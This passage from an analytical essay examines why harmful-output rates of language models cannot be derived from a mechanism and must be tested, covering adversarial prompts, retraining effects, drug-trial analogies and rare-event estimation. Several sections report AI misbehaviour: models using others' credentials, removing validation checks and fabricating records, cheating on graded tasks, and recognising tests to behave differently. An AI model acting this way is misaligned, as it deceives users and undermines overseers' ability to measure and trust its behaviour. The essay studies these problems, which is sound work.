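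The tools are supposed to let many AI agents write models, specifications and proofs in parallel, while a small trusted program checks the proofs. Ammann recognises that this makes the remaining human work more important. If machines do the proving, errors are most likely to survive in the specifications and assumptions, so the programme also funds ways for people to audit them, including run-time monitoring.

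The thesis also lists Dickson's earlier concern that a proof may be about a different system from the one in use. Someone who receives a DNA machine with a certificate cannot easily confirm that its circuits match the design in the proof. Ammann treats this as an open research question.

The first applications will be in cybersecurity, which Ammann chose because the need is urgent and there is a lot of room for progress. The objections about biology are weak in this field because programming languages have exact rules, which already provide much of the world model.

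Even for a formally verified system, the model can leave something out. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into such systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Proving that a program resists certain attacks is also easier than proving that it will never harm another system, because the second proof would need a model of every system the program might affect.

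ARIA did not cite any finding that world models are too hard to build as a reason for the change, so the new plan is not evidence that the critics were right. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and its possible applications still include power grids, supply chains and clinical trial design. Engineers already have good models of much of a power grid. Clinical trials would be a harder test, because the model would have to include how patients respond to a treatment that nobody fully understands yet.

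## Language models as systems with no known mechanism

The proof about following distances works because engineers know how cars slow down. A car is a mechanistic system, meaning that people can derive its behaviour from parts, such as brakes and tyres, whose laws they have tested separately. The parts of a language model are simpler, since each step is a basic operation such as multiplication or addition, but nobody can derive from them how often the model will respond harmfully. A limit on that rate therefore has to be based on tests.

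### What a mechanism adds to a measurement

When a system's mechanism is known, testers can calculate how much error each simplification should cause, as with the pendulum correction. If the measured error is different, something else is wrong. Suppose a developer claims a harmful-output rate of 0.1% for a language model, and a tester measures 0.3%. No theory predicts how much of the difference should come from a higher sampling temperature, longer conversations or another language.

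Knowing a system's mechanism also helps people predict its behaviour in untested conditions. Someone who has timed pendulums of one and two metres can predict that a 67-metre pendulum will take about 16.4 seconds per full swing, because the theory explains how length affects the period. Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the highest elicitation probabilities to make a similar kind of prediction. But nothing known about the model explains the line's slope, so nobody knows how far beyond the measured data the line stays straight.

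Finally, knowing the mechanism behind a rate can give us a reason to expect the rate to stay the same. A die lands on six about one time in six because its sides are alike, and it will keep doing so unless it is damaged.

A developer can save every weight in a language model and log every number it computes. For a model with 70 billion weights, the log would cover roughly 140 billion multiplications and additions per token, or 14 trillion for a response of 100 tokens. Anyone could recompute the response from this log, but they would have to run the model again to find out how it would have responded to a differently worded request. A complete log of one run would not have let Angell and colleagues predict how much the chance of a harmful response could rise when a request was reworded.

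The pendulum formula gives the period for any length. Researchers have no similarly short description of a language model that predicts its behaviour on many inputs without running it on each one. They have found parts of a mechanism, such as a direction in a model's internal activity linked to refusing, but nobody can yet use these to calculate the rate of harmful outputs.

### Where stable rates come from

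The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues in *Where do laws of nature come from?* that regular behaviour depends on an arrangement that produces it, which she calls a nomological machine. Such a machine has fixed enough components with stable enough capacities, and it runs repeatedly in a stable enough environment. The solar system is a rare natural example. People have to build most of the others, as the MICROSCOPE team did when they shielded two metal cylinders inside a satellite. In Cartwright's view, laws hold only relative to the successful operation of such a machine, and people tend to trust a regularity most when they understand the arrangement behind it.

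The rate at which a language model produces harmful outputs is a regularity that depends on the model's weights, its standing instructions and the inputs it receives. A complete safety claim describes much of this arrangement. The weights stay fixed until the next update, but the inputs may change daily. Since nobody understands how the arrangement produces the rate, nobody can tell in advance which changes will affect it. Adding a sentence to the standing instructions might have no effect or might multiply the rate by ten.

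Many philosophers reject Cartwright's view and think that the basic laws of physics hold everywhere, with or without a machine. Radioactive decay is also hard to reconcile with the view that a stable rate needs a known mechanism. Physicists measured half-lives in the early 1900s, more than two decades before quantum theory explained how alpha particles escape from a nucleus, and they were right to trust the results. But they had also heated and compressed radioactive samples and found no change in the rate. Not knowing the mechanism matters less when a rate has stayed the same under every condition tried, whereas people who vary the conditions for a language model often find large changes.

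### Why more data can make a test easier

When a theory predicts a number, such as a period of 2.021 seconds in physics, more precise measurement makes the test harder to pass because it narrows the range of results that agree with the prediction. Meehl (1967) argued in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* that greater precision usually makes the test easier to pass in psychology. Psychological theories typically predict only a direction, for example that girls will score higher than boys, and psychologists test them by trying to reject the hypothesis that there is no difference or a difference the other way.

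Meehl objected that the difference between two groups of people is almost never exactly zero. He and David Lykken had data on more than 55,000 school students in Minnesota, covering 45 miscellaneous variables such as birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking. They found a statistically significant relationship in 91% of the pairs of variables.

If theories were paired with experiments at random, half the theories would predict the right direction by luck, and a precise enough experiment would confirm nearly all of those. If the true difference is always a tenth of a standard deviation, a worthless theory has a 9% chance of a significant result in the predicted direction with 100 people in each group, 36% with 1,000 and 50% with 10,000.

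Meehl's worry applies to the claim that a new model is safer than the old one. Two versions of a model almost certainly differ at least slightly in their harmful-output rates, so a large enough test will find a difference. A training change unrelated to safety could therefore look like an improvement about half the time. One remedy is to decide beforehand how large an effect would be good enough, as Serlin and Lapsley proposed in their 1985 reply to Meehl, *Rationality in Psychological Research*. For example, a developer could claim that the new model's rate is at most half the old one's. More data would then make a false claim less likely to pass.

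A fixed limit of 0.1% already has this advantage, because a model at twice the limit is less likely to pass a larger test. It still differs from a prediction in physics because the developer chose the number rather than deriving it from a theory. The theory of gravity implies the period of a pendulum, so a successful test supports the theory and therefore its predictions for other pendulums. A model that passes the 0.1% test supports no such theory, so the result applies only to conditions like those in the test.

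### Inputs that an adversary chooses

A confidence bound applies to one input distribution, but attackers search for any prompt that produces harmful output. Suppose a prompt gets a harmful response half the time and makes up one in 10 million of the requests in the test distribution. It adds only 0.000005 percentage points to the harmful-output rate, and a test of 3,000 requests has a 0.03% chance of including it. If someone posts the prompt online and it grows to 1% of traffic, it adds half a percentage point, five times the permitted total, even though the model has not changed and the original test contained no mistake.

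A proof can sometimes cover every case at once. Bell's inequality, for example, has a short proof that applies to every pair of boxes that obeys local realism, even a pair built to deceive the experimenter. Nobody has a proof like this that covers a large language model's behaviour on every possible prompt.

Developers can instead imitate the attackers. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes AI agents that try to make a model misbehave, observe its response and adapt their next attempt. These agents have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing validation checks that were in the way, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. But a Ukrainian news report on the post, РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, points out that the results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources and do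 not show how often such misbehaviour occurs in real use.

A tester could get a rate by counting attackers instead of responses. If 299 people each attack a model for a day and all fail, the 95% upper bound on the share of such people who would succeed is 1%. The bound is valid only if the attackers are a random sample of the relevant population and work independently. Real attackers share their discoveries, so the bound would be little help in predicting the success rate in the week after the first success.

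### A retrained model is a new system

A bound also stops applying when the developer changes the weights. This is true of any system, but a known mechanism often makes it possible to calculate the effect of a change without measuring again. For example, lengthening a pendulum by 1% lengthens its period by 0.5%.

Small changes to a language model can have unexpected effects. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who in 2025 trained a model to write insecure code. The model then gave dangerous advice on unrelated subjects; for example, it told a bored user to try expired medicines. In a follow-up, a model trained to use nineteenth-century names for birds began to express nineteenth-century opinions about women.

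The effects of other training spread less far. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. This version cheated on graded tasks, but it was no worse than the ordinary model on requests that had nothing to do with hacking or grading. It would also carry out harmful requests if the prompt mentioned grading and a grader was clearly visible. Both studies started with narrow training, but the damage spread much further in the first, and no theory had predicted how far it would spread.

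Newer versions are not always safer. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-6.2 system card, the document that reports its safety tests, that resistance to attacks had fallen in some respects. OpenAI then adjusted what the models refuse, which changed the system again.

A developer can repeat the test for each version, but this requires many responses. A developer who updates a model every month needs 12 tests a year, or 35,940 harmless responses, to support a limit of 0.1% each time. Each test could also wrongly pass a bad version, so the chance of at least one wrong pass grows over the year.

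### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. In 2025, researchers from the MATS training programme and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks that involved software tools. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that all the models guessed "test" too often.

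Those models were asked directly, but newer figures show how often models recognise a test without being asked, although developers count different things. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models at OpenAI, comparing a test of whether a model respects warnings with similar decisions in real programming work. Depending on the model, the models mentioned a test in their written reasoning in 57.0 to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6 to 23.5% of runs of real work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

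Anthropic also looks in a model's internal activity for signs that it recognises it is being tested. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, it reported a high evaluation-awareness score in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that a transcript counts only if the internal signs of awareness are connected to a concrete choice by the model. The figure therefore leaves out any recognition that had no visible effect. *Gemini 4 Argon* (thezvi) describes evaluation awareness in Google's model of that name as much higher than before, but its effect as unclear.

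Researchers who read only what a model writes can miss most of the cases in which it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports internal signs of awareness in 6.8% of conversation turns, but the model also mentioned it in only 0.3% of turns. Another 9.4% were unclear. Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

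### How much a clean test is worth

Suppose a model gives no harmful responses in 3,000 trials, but it recognises 80% of them as tests and is always harmless when it does. The 2,400 recognised trials would have been clean however dangerous the model is in ordinary use. Only the other 600 provide evidence about unrecognised requests. The 95% upper bound on the harmful-output rate for such requests is therefore

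1 − 0.05^(1/600) = 0.498%

or about 0.5% instead of 0.1%. The table gives the bound for other shares and the number of clean trials that would bring it down to 0.1%.

| Trials recognised as tests | Trials that count | 95% upper bound | Clean trials needed for a bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 | 0.10% | 2,995 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 0.20% | 5,990 |
| 80% | 600 | 0.50% | 14,975 |
| 95% | 150 | 1.98% | 59,900 |
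| 99% | 30 | 9.5% | 299,500 |

A model may also mistake some real requests for tests and be harmless for that reason. Let a be the share of test requests that the model takes for tests, and b the share of real ones. The upper bound on the overall rate in use is then approximately

3(1 − b)/[n(1 − a)]

With n = 3,000 and a = 80%, it is 0.5% if b is zero and 0.4% if b is 20%. If a and b are equal, it returns to 0.1%. A model that always suspected a test, both in tests and in use, would not weaken the evidence.

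These calculations assume that the model's chance of recognising a test doesn't depend on how dangerous the request is, which is doubtful. OpenAI says that obstacles that seem designed to test a particular behaviour can give a test away, and openly dangerous requests may do the same. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 requests are openly dangerous, and the model recognises all of them as tests, along with 2,100 of the milder ones. It still recognises 80% of the tests, but the 600 it doesn't recognise include no openly dangerous requests. If the same mix of requests arrived in real use and the model no longer suspected a test, it could respond harmfully to every openly dangerous one. The overall rate of harmful responses would then be at least 10%, although the calculation gave an upper bound of 0.5%.

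### Recognition can make a model look worse

The calculation also assumes that a model is always harmless when it recognises a test, but Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

The success rate varied with the purpose that a model attributed to the test. Infobae reports that it was 61.3% when a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% when the model thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material. This makes sense, because a model that mistakes a warning for a planted instruction has a reason to ignore it. These figures are only correlations, but Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but naming the right or the wrong purpose moved the success rate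 substantially in opposite directions. The test matched the real cases only roughly, and six models from one company are a small sample.

A small experiment with a newer model had a different result. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without a line describing the task as part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% and 53%. The work took a couple of days and the comparison covers a single task, so peralice calls it very tentative. The result may not contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the added line also hints at the purpose of the test.

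Researchers can also interfere directly with a model's recognition of tests. Anthropic suppressed internal features associated with artificial scenarios in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model then mentioned tests much less and sometimes misbehaved more, though it still behaved at least as well as earlier models, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. This is better evidence than a correlation, but suppressing the features also changes the model, so the result may not hold exactly for the version people use. Anthropic reported that internal activity in the later Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguishes tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour have so far been modest.

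If recognition had no effect on behaviour, all 3,000 clean trials would count and the bound would be 0.1%. So a developer needs to measure the effect of recognition as well as its frequency. Cheema complains that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 gives hardly any estimate of the effect's direction or size.

Without that estimate, a developer could use recognition to excuse any bad result, arguing that the model misunderstood the test. Meehl criticised psychologists for similarly blaming a doubtful auxiliary assumption whenever a prediction failed. Hsu and Arnesen's findings make the developer's argument plausible for some models, but anyone who relies on it should have to show the effect in a separate experiment, as the MICROSCOPE team did for its masking.

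One remedy is to make the tests more realistic. Tests built from real conversations, like those of Williams and colleagues, remove many artificial cues. But when a model uses software tools, the test has to simulate the tools' replies, and OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in these replies can reveal the test. Newer models may also recognise a test that earlier models did not.

### The comparison with drug trials

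Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although nobody fully understands how it works. Regulators approve drugs of unknown mechanism if randomised trials show that the benefits outweigh the harms. These examples suggest that safety claims do not always require a known mechanism, and some of this reasoning applies to language models.

Random assignment is the part of drug testing that carries over best to language models. A drug trial assigns patients at random to the drug or a placebo, so other differences between the groups balance out on average, including those nobody has thought of. A developer can similarly assign real conversations at random to an old or a new model, and any difference in harmful outputs beyond chance then comes from the model. The model is also less likely to detect that it is being tested, because the users are real. But the new model must already be in use,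 at least on a small scale, and the trial measures the difference under present conditions without putting an upper bound on the rate of harmful outputs under later ones.

Doctors who apply a trial's result to future patients have to assume that those patients will respond like the people in the trial. This is often reasonable because human biology changes slowly and each tablet contains the same molecule. A company that changes the molecule has to test the new drug. AI developers could follow the same rule and test each retrained model as a new product, though they release new versions far more often than drug companies release new molecules.

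Unlike most diseases, bacterial infections adapt to treatment. An antibiotic that succeeded in its trials can fail years later because resistant strains have spread, so doctors keep checking whether it still works. Attackers also adapt to defences, but a new method of attack can spread online within days.

Blinding is the condition that language models are least likely to meet. In a good drug trial, patients and doctors do not know who is getting the drug, because their expectations could affect the result. Unlike a drug, a language model can respond to being tested, so the tester has to prevent it from recognising the test. The recognition rates above suggest that this often fails.

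Even a perfect trial can miss rare harm. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has a 74% chance of containing no cases. Regulators therefore collect reports of side effects after approval. Even when a drug's mechanism is unknown, they know things such as how quickly the body clears it and how its effects change with the dose, and they approve it only for certain patients and doses. The comparison with medicine therefore supports releasing a fixed version of a model to limited groups and monitoring it closely, but not treating 3,000 clean responses before release as an upper limit on harm in unrestricted use.

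### Calculating rare outputs from the inside

Some researchers want to supply part of the missing mechanism. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton set out the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). Given an input distribution D, a model M and a rule C that returns 1 for a bad output and 0 for any other, the aim is to estimate

P[C(M(x)) = 1] for x drawn from D

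With any practical number of samples, plain sampling can't distinguish a probability of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20.

Wu and Hilton simplified the task to estimating the probability that a model's most likely next token is one particular token. One approach they tried, a form of importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the token and corrects the estimate for the search. The other fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extends it to rare values. Both beat plain sampling, and the first worked better. It also required less understanding of the model, since it still gets its estimate by running inputs.

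Later work has continued in both directions. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-9 by working through a series of more common events, much as RareTrap does. It also proposes a way to score such estimates, because underestimates can hide real failures and overestimates waste effort on false alarms.

Hilton's group at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation, turned to calculation without sampling. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes the group's move in 2025 to a more concrete goal, predicting a network's outputs better than random sampling does. The group's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that an algorithm that uses the network's structure can estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by Hilton, explains how this grew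 out of the 2024 work.

The average output of some network units can be calculated without running them on any inputs. For example, many networks contain units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. If the input to such a unit follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006 because of sampling error.

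ARC's algorithm, cumulant propagation, extends this idea to whole networks. It describes the numbers in each layer by their averages, spread and other measures of their distribution's shape, and calculates how each layer changes these measures. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the estimates are much more accurate than random sampling for simple networks with many units per layer, and also demonstrates estimates of low probabilities.

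These networks had random weights, however. The algorithm goes back to a 2022 ARC paper on the presumption of independence, which means treating quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. Butler and Finelli's example of separately written programs that sometimes fail together shows that this presumption can be badly wrong for rare failures. Training creates dependencies between a network's units, and these may be what makes a language model useful or dangerous. An estimate that omits one such dependency could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, and it comes with no confidence bound to show the developer how large the error might be.

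If the method worked for trained language models, a developer could recalculate the rate after each update instead of collecting thousands of new responses. The estimate would still depend on an input distribution, so attackers could make it obsolete. The problem of recognition could also remain, because if the distribution describes requests that look like tests, the calculation will give the rate for a model that recognises them as tests.

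ARC plans to go further by estimating how often a model would cause a catastrophe and training it until the estimate is acceptably low. This also requires an exact rule for scoring outcomes, so the definition of harm would matter as much as it does for a judge. Training against an estimate can lower it by making it inaccurate instead of making the model safer, so ARC wants an estimator that stays accurate during this training. ARC's executive director calls the agenda "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.
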